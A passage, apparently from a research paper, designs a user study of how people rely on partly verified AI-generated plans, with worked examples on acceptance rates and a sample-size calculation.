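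Participants must be able to find the faults outside the verifier's coverage by reading the folder. Fok and Weld argue that it is unfair to judge reliance purely by outcomes, and participants should not lose marks for missing a problem they could not have foreseen, such as a fallen tree. The researchers should record who looks up the clinic's hours in the folder, and ask afterwards which requirements participants thought the system had checked.

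Comparing the first two groups would test the effect of the grounded facts, and comparing the second and third would test the effect of the marks. Results for faults inside and outside coverage should be reported separately, because an average could hide a serious problem. Suppose that, compared with narration, marked explanations reduce acceptance of faults inside coverage by 30 percentage points but raise acceptance of faults outside it by 10. If 100 proposed plans include 20 with each kind of fault, people will wrongly accept six fewer plans of the first kind and two more of the second, or four fewer overall. But if the loop discards every plan the validator rejects, people never see the first kind, so the only effect of marked explanations is the two extra mistakes.

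Such a study would need far more people than the two studies on plans had. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60% requires about 385 independent judgements per group. Each person would judge four plans with faults outside the verifier's coverage, but one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.2, each of the four groups needs about 155 people, or 620 in total. The plans should also be long enough to be tedious to check by eye, since highlighted paths helped only in the largest mazes.
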